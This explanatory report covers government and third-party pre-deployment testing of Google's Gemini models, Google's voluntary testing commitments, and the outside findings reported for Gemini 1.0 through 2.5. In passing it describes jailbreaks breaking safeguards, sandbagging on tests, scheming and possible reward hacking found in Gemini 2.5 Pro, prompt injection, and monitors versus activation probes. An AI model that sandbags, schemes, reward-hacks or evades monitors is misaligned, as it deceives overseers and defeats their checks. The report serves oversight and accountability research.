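# External pre-deployment testing of Google's Gemini models by governments and third parties

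## What is external pre-deployment testing, and who tests Gemini?

Gemini is a family of AI models developed by Google DeepMind, a division of Google (Fortune, 2025). Google released the first, Gemini 1.0, in December 2023 and had reached Gemini 4 by the autumn of 2026. The models answer questions, write software and use tools to carry out longer tasks.

In external pre-deployment testing, people outside an AI developer test its model before release. They look mainly for severe dangers, such as real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent such help. Gemini's outside testers include a British government body, an American one and several private firms.

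### Why a developer lets outsiders in

Google tests its models throughout development, but like any company testing its own product, it has a financial interest in the results. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing on Google's behalf in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that outside partners help the company find "potential blindspots". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says more bluntly that it values its own use of third parties as protection against "self-confirmation".

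Government testers can also bring knowledge that a company lacks. A company can hire virologists and professional hackers, but it does not hold a state's classified files on weapons programmes or foreign hacking groups, so it may misjudge whether an alarming answer would really help an attacker. When American and British officials jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, specialists from the US National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security took part, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The testers found o1 about as capable as the models they compared it to, except on some hacking problems involving cryptography, where it was more capable.

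Governments take part in testing because they want early warning. If officials learn that a model can find flaws in banking software some weeks before its release, they can use that time to get the flaws fixed. Anthropic at first declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it could expose weaknesses in the computers of banks, governments and hospitals. Concern over Mythos prompted an executive order on early government access, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

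### What the testers look for

Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD holders in biology on more than 280 open-ended questions in the field. The PhD holders scored 38%. Models first passed that score in early 2024, and by 2025 the best of them beat it by about 60% in relative terms.

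The hard part of a capability test is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated tries. A tester who does this poorly will underrate the model. The institute's staff once spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools for one leading model, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

In safeguard tests, testers pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's refusals and filters. The UK institute compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known trick to break the earlier one, and more than seven hours and a newly invented attack to break the later one. The institute had managed to break every system it had tested up to then. It doesn't name the developers in these results, so readers can't treat them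 as scores for Gemini.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an essay from the AI safety group FAR.AI, argues for testing both a model's capabilities and its protections. A model may look safe only because it is too weak to do harm, so testing capabilities alone doesn't show whether its protections would hold on a stronger successor. Testing only the protections doesn't show how much damage would follow when someone gets past them.

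Alignment tests check whether a model misbehaves without being asked to, for example by deceiving its users or working around the people overseeing it. One worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The UK institute's researchers found that some models could do this when told to, but by late 2025 they had not caught any of the models they had tested doing it unprompted. A model that hid its skill would also get a falsely reassuring score on capability tests.

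### How much of the model a tester can reach

What testers can find depends heavily on the access the developer gives them. The most limited access is the public product, which anyone can use, but only after the model is released. To test earlier, an outsider needs private access to the unreleased model. This is usually black-box access, which means the tester can send prompts and read the answers but can't see the model's inner workings.

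With the developer's filters on, testers use the model roughly as a customer would, with separate programs screening prompts and blocking dangerous answers. This works well for testing safeguards but poorly for testing capabilities, because a blocked answer doesn't show what the model could have written. With the filters off, the model may still refuse to answer because of its training, and testers have to guess whether it lacked the knowledge or was only refusing. Using a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, removes most of that doubt.

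The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reported that the deepest access any outside tester had to Gemini 2.5 Pro was black-box access with the filters off. By its account, which draws on Google's technical report and survey answers, no outside tester had a helpful-only version.

A deeper level of access lets testers examine a model's inner workings. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers gives as examples a model's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it works), its logits (the raw scores from which it picks each next word) and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The UK institute's work on sandbagging suggests that such access can help. Its researchers compared monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning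 with probes that read its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well however hard the task was, while the output monitors got worse as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task, both lost accuracy, so internal access doesn't guarantee accurate monitoring.

The version a tester receives also matters. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at many points during training, and an early checkpoint differs slightly from the model the public will use.

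Testers keep their prompts secret because a model that has seen the test questions in advance can score well without having the skill. Isaac and colleagues compare such a model to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. Developers also protect their model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. In past high-stakes tests, Isaac and colleagues write, one side had to compromise. In August 2026 Google announced a pilot meant to avoid this, with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The partners ran confidential tests on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment, where cryptographic checks kept the prompts from Google and the weights from the testers. Google's announcement does not make clear whether that model was already public, so the pilot may not count as pre-deployment testing.

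### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government organisation that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. It started work in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Google has tested its "most capable models" with the institute from the start, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025).

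Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) announced an agreement with Google DeepMind that covers tests before and after release and allows for work in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations across all developers, but NIST did not say how many involved Gemini. NIST also wrote that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, but it did not say whether Google does.

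Apollo Research is a private organisation best known for alignment tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for strategic deception and for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal the model's developers did not intend.

In a Google post, Isaac and Larter name the private firms Vaultis and Dreadnode, alongside Apollo Research, as partners who test Google's models, "including Gemini 3". They do not say what each partner tested for or whether the testing of Gemini 3 took place before its release, so the post is evidence of outside testing but not of pre-deployment testing.

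### Google's own rules and its documents

Google DeepMind first published its rules for severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. The current version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It centres on critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. For example, a model reaches the cyber level when it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks that one should expect additional harm "at severe scale". Other levels concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm.

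Google checks a new frontier model against these levels before its first external deployment, though it may skip the check for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. It mainly uses "early warning evaluations", with alert thresholds meant to trip before a model reaches a critical level. Google involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it considerable discretion. One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but says it relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

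The public learns about a model's tests mostly from what Google publishes. A model card is a short document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, and Google may revise it after publication. A technical report is much longer, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens such reports to academic papers. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would issue its fuller safety report "once per model family", so a model can be in use with only a model card to describe it. An AI governance expert objected that specialised versions of a model can behave very differently from the original.

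Google has since published longer safety documents, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The Argon report, dated October, has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google had announced on 30 September that it would release Argon only to a limited group for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

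### Who decides on a release

No outside tester can block a Gemini release. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google releases a model that has reached one of the listed capability levels once "the appropriate governance function" within the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google decides how to respond to any problems testers report.

In most places the testing is also voluntary, as were the safety pledges that Google made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The American executive order of June 2026 "encourages—but does not require" early access for the government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A developer may give federal testers up to 30 days with a model that has advanced hacking ability before it shares the model with other trusted partners. The order does not oblige the company to wait for the results, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates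 Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Later that month Google and OpenAI were submitting models for review while the White House was still urging Meta to join, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, CBS News reported.

The European code is stricter. A company that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators assess its models for the most serious risks, unless a model is provably as safe as an earlier one or the company has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

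Governments can also use other powers after a model is released. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks.

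## What did Google promise about outside testing?

Between June 2023 and May 2024, Google joined four public promises that address outside testing, and since May 2024 it has also had its own rules. A government announced each promise, usually in firmer terms than the companies had agreed to. All four are voluntary, so what Google committed to depends on the exact wording, including words such as "or" and "as appropriate".

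### Early access for the British government

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first promise on 12 June 2023 in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023). He said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access would help the government build better evaluations and understand the systems' opportunities and risks. Sunak mentioned the promise in one sentence of a speech that was mostly about investment and the British technology industry.

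Read strictly, the promise of "early or priority access" is hard to break. "Early" suggests that officials get a model before the public does, but "priority" may only mean being served first once the model is on sale, and a company could choose to offer either. Sunak did not say which models the promise covered, how long before release the government would receive them, or what would happen if a company held one back. He presented the access as part of a research programme, alongside £100 million for an expert taskforce, and not as a check that a model had to pass before release. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

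### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Google and six other companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first is to do "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out what harm it could do. The companies agreed to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, models that use tools or control physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as discrimination.

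The outside testers in this commitment are "independent domain experts", and it does not mention government testers. In the second commitment, the companies promise to "work toward" sharing information with governments and with one another. This includes information about dangers and attempts to get around safeguards, but not access to the models.

The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of models that a new one had to surpass. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each new model's release. If it means July 2023, the commitments probably cover every leading Gemini model. If it means the release date, they would not require external red-teaming of a Gemini model that was slightly less powerful than a rival's when it came out.

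The timing is a little vague too. The red-teaming pledge covers "all major public releases of new models within scope" but doesn't explicitly say the testing will happen before release. The White House fact sheet published with the commitments, kept as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, does say that the companies will have their own staff and outsiders test the security of their systems "before their release". KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* likewise described the pledges as the first time all of these companies had agreed to let outside experts in before release. The commitments themselves give this reading some support, because they require the companies to report on adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which would presumably be done before deployment.

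In the sixth commitment, Google promised to publish a report for each significant new model within scope, covering the safety evaluations it ran, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It may leave out results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. The commitment sets no deadline, so publishing a report weeks after the model's release does not clearly break it.

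The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House did not specify who would decide when that had happened.

### The Bletchley statement

The United Kingdom held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies took part in a session on testing, with Google and Google DeepMind listed separately. The outcome was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement giving the host's account of what the participants agreed.

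The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. Only the governments took on a role in outside evaluation. They recognised that it is increasingly up to them to see that frontier models "developed within their countries" undergo external evaluations, which should take place both before and after deployment. The companies accepted a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing", which they could meet with their own staff. Nothing in the text obliges a developer to hand over a model. The participants also expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice.

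Britain could reasonably count Gemini among the models developed within its borders, because Google DeepMind is based in London and Sunak had pointed out in June that Google had brought its whole AI division together under Google DeepMind. The British government clearly expected to test such models. At the summit, it launched what is now the UK AI Security Institute and set it a first milestone of having its evaluations ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

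Officials and journalists soon described the outcome of Bletchley in firmer terms than the statement did. In a press release on the day, the UK government (2023) announced that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". The following May, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported as fact that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing. It also cited a Politico story from late April 2024 that said three of the four had yet to give the institute that access. These reports are decent evidence of what people believed the companies had promised, but weak evidence about Google, since they do not identify the three.

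### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most detailed of the four promises. The UK government published them on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Google was among the first sixteen signatories. The full text, also available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments and an introduction that also contains pledges.

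They apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is broader than the White House's because it includes models that only equal the best one. It would probably still exclude small, cheap Gemini models.

Two of the eight commitments deal directly with outside testers, and they require different things.

Under commitment I, Google must assess the risks of a frontier model at several points in its life, "including before deploying that model or system". This requirement is unqualified, but the wording on outside testing is weaker. Risk assessments "should consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and the possible outside evaluators are independent third parties, the companies' home governments, and other bodies that those governments consider suitable. Google should therefore take outside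 results into account where it thinks that appropriate, but commitment I does not oblige it to commission any outside evaluations, so there may be none to consider.

The Seoul text defines a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Google signed at Seoul, not Google DeepMind, and Google's headquarters are in California, so its home government is the US government. NIST announced the US government's testing agreement with Google DeepMind in 2026. The UK institute could still qualify as an independent evaluator or as one of the other suitable bodies, but the Seoul text gives it no special standing with Google.

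Commitment VIII requires Google to "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its safety framework is adequate, and checking that it keeps to the framework. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so, but not by staying silent. It is less clear how specific the explanation has to be. One could argue that a general paragraph in a policy document is enough, or that readers need to know who tested each model, since the commitment refers to assessing the risks of "their AI models and systems".

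Commitment VII adds a broader duty of public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. Google should still share what it withholds from the public with "trusted actors", such as its home government, again "as appropriate".

The introduction has the firmest wording on testing. In it, the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", and the first practice listed is internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", with no qualifier such as "as appropriate". However, the introduction does not require testing before release, and it lets each company choose the testers.

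To show how they were keeping the commitments, Google and the other signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. This is the only deadline in the four promises. Nobody defined "deploying", so it is open to argument whether an experimental or preview release counts.

### What Google's own framework adds

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement set that deadline. One of the framework's four core components was to involve outsiders "where appropriate". Under "future work", Google promised to explore how to involve independent third parties in assessing and reducing risks, and said it was considering internal policies for alerting outside bodies when a model reached a threshold. Other companies were no further along. *Common Elements of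 Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that all three early company policies stated an intention to "explore accountability mechanisms" such as third-party oversight.

Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, less than a week before the French summit. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind called the Seoul commitments an important step and hoped the new version would contribute to the same effort. This was the first version of the framework to mention outside testing, which it treated as an optional supplement to Google's own tests. Google DeepMind wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed their expertise for a further signal about how close a model was to a critical capability level.

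The same version dropped the future-work item on involving outside authorities and partly replaced it with a disclosure clause. According to the complete copy in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), Google aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This information may include test results and plans for protections. The clause does not offer officials access to the model, and it applies only after Google has identified such a risk. It therefore gives governments no way to check Google's results for a model that appears safe.

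Version 3.0, from September 2025, changed "where appropriate" to "where required or appropriate". Google DeepMind did not explain whose requirements it meant, but the most likely source is the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires independent evaluators. The same version also referred to managing "systemic risk", the term used in the European law. The passage on assessing models no longer included the sentence about additional external evaluators. Google wrote instead that its analysis would include reviewing external evaluations "as appropriate", and that it "may engage" outside actors, "including governments".

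Version 3.1 (April 2026) keeps nearly all of this wording. Google DeepMind added that internal and external experts would help "as needed" when it tests models against the new, lower tracked levels. After two years of revision, the framework gives outside testing more prominence but still does not plainly state that someone outside Google will test each new frontier model before release.

The framework also contains little that addresses commitment VIII. Google explains that outsiders may take part in assessing models, the first of the commitment's three subjects. For the other two, the adequacy of the framework and Google's adherence to it, version 3.1 describes a review at least once a year that goes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". Google may draw on outside research and on information from industry forums, but it mentions no outside auditor. This suggests that no outsider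 has a fixed role in checking the company's compliance, though Google doesn't say so directly.

This vagueness is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies and found commitments so loose that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, about three times the median score.

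### How far do the promises bind Google?

None of the four promises gives a particular testing body the right to receive every new Gemini model, sets a number of days for testing, or specifies whether testers may work with the filters off. Google has not promised to let testers publish what they find or to wait for their results before releasing a model. There is no penalty for breaking the promises, and no one is responsible for judging whether Google has kept them.

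| Promise | What Google owes | Trigger | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for the UK government, June 2023 | "Early or priority" access to models | None stated | None |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | External red-teaming and a public report | Major public release of a model beyond the industry frontier | None beyond public criticism |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Its own safety testing, and collaboration with governments | The next generation of models, before and after deployment | None |
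| Seoul introduction, May 2024 | External red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Any frontier model, with no date | None |
| Seoul commitment I | A risk assessment that considers outside results "as appropriate" | Deployment of a frontier model | None |
| Seoul commitment VIII | An explanation of how outsiders take part, "if at all" | None stated | None beyond public criticism |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Outside involvement "where required or appropriate" | Google's judgement, or an outside legal requirement | Google's internal governance, unless a law applies |

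One fair reading is that Google took on a firm duty to give governments access before release. Sunak announced that Google DeepMind had committed to give access, Google took part in a summit session whose outcome called for external tests before deployment, and six months later it signed a text that lists governments among the evaluators. The British government built an institute on that understanding. Since Google let Sunak announce its promise and then attended the summit, it cannot easily object that the sentence contained an "or". This reading is strongest for the UK institute and for Google's most powerful models. But it relies on a speech, a chair's summary and other people's expectations, and the Seoul text, the most carefully drafted of the four, does not contain the duty.

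The other fair reading is that Google promised only what that text states. It must assess its frontier models before deploying them, consider outside results where it finds them relevant, and explain what part, if any, outsiders play. Google decides whether a government gets a model early. This reading fits the words better, especially "as appropriate" and "if at all", and a company that wanted to bind itself to government testing could have used clearer language. Critics later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, a charge that was much easier to support on the first reading.

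Even on the second reading, Google must have someone outside the company red-team its strongest models, because the White House and Seoul pledges to do so are not qualified by "as appropriate". It may choose a private firm over a government. It must also tell the public how outsiders are involved. Google would fully honour Sunak's announcement but arguably break commitment VIII if it gave the UK institute a new model a month before release and published nothing about it.

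## What outside testing did Google report for Gemini 1.0 to 2.5?

For each Gemini generation from 1.0 to 2.5, Google summarised the outside testers' work in a technical report or model card instead of publishing their reports. The summaries grew from one paragraph on Gemini 1.0 to several pages on Gemini 2.5, but Google still did not name the testers.

### Gemini 1.0: subjects without findings

Google announced Gemini 1.0 in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano, on 6 December 2023 in *Learn more about Gemini, our most capable AI model* (2023). It released Pro immediately but held back Ultra, the most capable. Google was still running safety checks on Ultra, including "red-teaming by trusted external parties", according to IFA Berlin's *Google launches Gemini AI*. It released Ultra in February 2024 through a paid product, Gemini Advanced. By Google's account, outsiders tested Ultra before its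 release, but Google did not disclose whether they had also tested Pro.

In the first version of its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google wrote a single paragraph on outside testing, saying that external groups were stress-testing its models on a range of issues, including those in the White House commitments, and reporting back periodically. Google later expanded the report and listed the subjects tested: autonomous replication (whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help); hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and societal risks such as bias and factual errors. The groups worked for some weeks on a checkpoint from December 2023, mostly with the safety filters on.

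Google published no findings from these outside groups, but it did publish results from its own tests. For example, experts graded the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

Google's security red team, which combined its own staff with external experts, found that simple jailbreaks could get early versions of the model to comply with requests that involved promoting violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google says the finding allowed it to fix the problem in later versions. The finding may partly reflect outside work, but Google did not say how much the external experts contributed.

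Outsiders also tested Gemini Advanced itself. Google collected feedback from 120 power users, influencers and "thought-leaders", and an outside vendor recruited another 50 power users. A partner agency supplied testers with security backgrounds, who tried jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads). Google did not report the dates or findings of this testing, so it may not have happened before release. The power users' testing also seems closer to a product trial than to a search for severe dangers.

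### Gemini 1.5: high-level results

Google previewed Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024, a week after Ultra's release. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), a post on a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the public evidence that May. It found that Google had shared both Ultra and 1.5 Pro with unspecified outside groups to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment. For 1.5 Pro, Google published high-level results. According to the post, the groups "apparently" included the UK institute, which is weaker evidence than a statement from Google or the institute.

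By Stein-Perlman's count, this was the only recent case of a leading company giving an outside evaluator access before deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic had last done so in the first half of 2023. Stein-Perlman nevertheless called Google's sharing "minimal", because the testers received a safety-trained model and could not train it further.

The same post distinguishes external red-teaming from external model evaluation. In red-teaming, experts in a subject such as biology probe a model open-endedly, for perhaps ten hours each. In a model evaluation, a specialist team runs a standard set of tests that it may have spent around 10,000 hours developing. Google describes its outside testing as a mixture of "structured evaluations, qualitative probing, and unstructured red teaming" but doesn't say how much of each the groups did, so the description would fit either a few days of conversation with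 the model or a large technical study.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the FAR.AI essay, also criticised Google for reporting only tests of Gemini 1.5 with its protections in place, and for giving a limited explanation of its methods and results.

The researchers then ran a small test of their own, which was not pre-deployment testing because the models were already public. On multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%, the lowest of four models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15% and GPT-4o with half. The researchers presented the test only as an illustration of their method, but it shows that outsiders can publish scores and comparisons without giving away dangerous details.

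### Gemini 2.0: a late and partial account

Google launched an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024. Demis Hassabis (2024), in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, called it the company's "workhorse model". Google released the standard version on 5 February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Feb 2025)*, and an experimental version of the larger 2.0 Pro at the same time.

Google published a model card for 2.0 Flash on 15 April, 69 days after the standard release. The *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists automated tests, red-teaming by "specialist teams", and checks by Google staff outside the development team, but does not mention outside testers. This omission alone does not show that no outside testing took place. Google later covered the 2.0 models in its June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5.

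In that report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that outsiders had tested 2.0 Pro, including an early version, but it reported no findings specific to that model. It also wrote that it had "not carried out external safety testing on the Flash models". This is one of the few places where the record indicates that Google arranged no external testing, not just that it disclosed none. The statement covers the period up to June 2025 and doesn't rule out independent tests by a government or researcher.

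Google said its testing programme focuses on the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability. This rule is defensible because outside experts have limited time and a model well behind the frontier is less likely to bring new dangers. At its release, 2.0 Flash ranked 11th of the 111 models that Epoch AI tracked. If the White House commitments measure a model against the frontier at its release, they did not require outside testing of 2.0 Flash either.

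The weakness of the rule is that it compares each model with its contemporaries, so a model can be more capable than an older one that outsiders examined and still receive no outside testing. In Google's own results, 2.0 Flash outscored 1.5 Pro, a model Google had considered worth testing externally a year earlier. Flash scored 60.1% to 1.5 Pro's 59.1% on a benchmark of expert-written science questions, and 90.9% to 86.5% in mathematics.

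Google's more general statements from around this time do not show that an outsider tested any particular Gemini 2.0 model. In answers published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Google says that both internal and external teams take part in its red-teaming. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) names organisations such as the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons as partners on responsible AI.

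### Gemini 2.5 Pro: findings by subject

Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its technical report on 17 June, when the model became generally available. Google had said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that the report would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. In the meantime, a revision of the April model card mentioned outside testers but did not describe their findings.

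The outside groups mainly tested Preview 05-06 of 2.5 Pro. They did not test the final, generally available version, but Google ran its own dangerous-capability tests on versions up to 06-17. The public had been using an earlier version since March, so most of the outside testing that Google described came after the first public release of 2.5 Pro but before general availability.

The groups included civil society and commercial organisations, and Google paid them. The report did not name any group or mention a government tester. The word "included" means there may have been others, so the report is not evidence that governments did no testing.

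**Autonomy.** One group tested the model for scheming, using tasks that called for deception or sabotage. The researchers suggested that the model was about as good at scheming as the other models they had evaluated, and that it was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. They saw a possibility of minor harms such as reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Google did not name the comparison models or publish any scores.

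**Hacking.** Testers built simulated company networks with realistic software flaws and simulated users whom an attacker might try to trick. They checked whether the model helped attackers find and exploit flaws, plan attacks, or do repetitive work at a larger scale. They concluded that the model was capable and showed a "marked increase in ability" over Gemini 1.5 Pro. A comparison with 2.0 Pro, which outsiders had also tested, would have been more informative about the latest improvement.

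Google reported more specific results from its own hacking tests. The model solved six of the 12 hardest challenges on a new benchmark, and its overall results crossed an alert threshold, though Google judged that it had not reached the critical capability level. Outside testers also looked for weaknesses to prompt injection, including in the way the model calls other software, but Google published no results from that work.

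**Chemical and biological weapons.** A team of specialists in subjects such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a fixed mission. They questioned the model to build a plan within set limits on time and resources, and the plan was graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. The model gave detailed and often accurate help with experiments, but the outside researchers found the steps "too broad and high level to enable a malicious actor". This work was particularly useful because Google's internal evidence on chemistry came from multiple-choice questions, not open-ended tests.

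**Radiological and nuclear weapons.** Another group asked single questions across the whole subject, then explored the riskiest topics in longer conversations. It found the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. The group did not measure uplift (how much better an attacker would do with the model than without it), so it did not fully assess the danger.

**Societal risks.** Outside researchers tested whether the model recognised and complied with harmful requests related to radicalisation and damage to democracy. Google had no internal tests that closely matched these subjects. It did not publish the findings, writing only that it had passed them to the relevant teams for monitoring and mitigation "where necessary".

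Google said that it received the testers' analyses along with the raw material, including the prompts and the model's answers. Its specialists then rated how serious each output was, noted whether it crossed a critical capability level, and passed the findings to the teams responsible for the model and for product policy. Google therefore made the final judgement of severity, although the testers wrote their reports independently. Because it received the prompts, Google could also see the test questions, a problem that Google DeepMind (2026) later tried to avoid in its pilot of double-blind tests.

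However, Google's report does not identify any change to Gemini 2.5 Pro that resulted from an outside finding, though such findings may have led to fixes. Google's clearest response to testing was a plan to test hacking ability more often and speed up work on protections, and it attributed that plan to its internal tests.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: unfinished tests and new protections

On 1 August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once, along with a model card that covered the outside testing. In the card, Google DeepMind compared this testing to an external audit because the outside groups chose their own methods. The comparison is limited, since company auditors normally sign a published opinion and these groups remained anonymous.

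The outside tests were also unfinished. Interim results on weapons showed that the model was good at breaking down complex questions and had "specific and sometimes actionable technical capability", though it still made mistakes that only an expert would notice. This is more worrying than the testers' finding that 2.5 Pro's steps were too general to help an attacker. Interim results on hacking showed abilities similar to those of earlier models. Outside testing for deception was still under way, and Google concluded from its internal tests that the model had not reached the relevant critical level. For the automation of AI research, Google reported only internal tests.

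Google could defend releasing the model at this stage because it had run its own full set of tests and had interim results from outside testers. Under the Seoul commitments, companies also agreed only to consider outside results "as appropriate". But if the remaining tests had revealed something serious, the public would already have had the model.

Outside experts did influence this release through a separate exercise. Google had eight internal and seven external experts red-team the model on specific weapons scenarios, covering each stage of an attack by someone with few resources. The experts then estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that it gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the process, but Google did not publish their numerical estimates.

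Google said it decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons mainly because of this exercise and the model's general capabilities. Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, so it released Deep Think with extra protections. These included measures to block dangerous answers, a system that flags suspicious use for human review, and the ability to disable abusive accounts. Google also attacked these protections to look for weaknesses.

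This is the strongest evidence in the Gemini 1.0 to 2.5 documents that outsiders affected how Google released a model. But the testing was not quite independent, because Google organised it and combined its staff's judgements with those of the seven outside experts. Readers therefore can't know whether the outsiders alone would have reached the same conclusion.

### Did outside testing increase?

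The table shows the number of days from a model's first public release, including experimental and preview versions, to Google's first substantial account of outside testing. The figures for 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro are upper limits because both accounts were public by 24 May 2024, when Stein-Perlman discussed them. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unless otherwise noted.

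| Release | First public release | Named testers | Named governments | Areas tested | Outside findings printed | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Ultra | 8 February 2024 | None | None | Autonomy, weapons, hacking, societal risks | None from the independent groups | At most 106 |
| 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 (limited preview) | Groups unspecified | UK institute "apparently" involved, according to Stein-Perlman | Dangerous capabilities | High-level results | At most 99 |
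| 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 (experimental) | Not applicable | None | No outside testing arranged by Google as of June 2025 | Not applicable | 188, to the statement that there was none |
| 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 (experimental) | None | None | Not disclosed by model | None | 132 |
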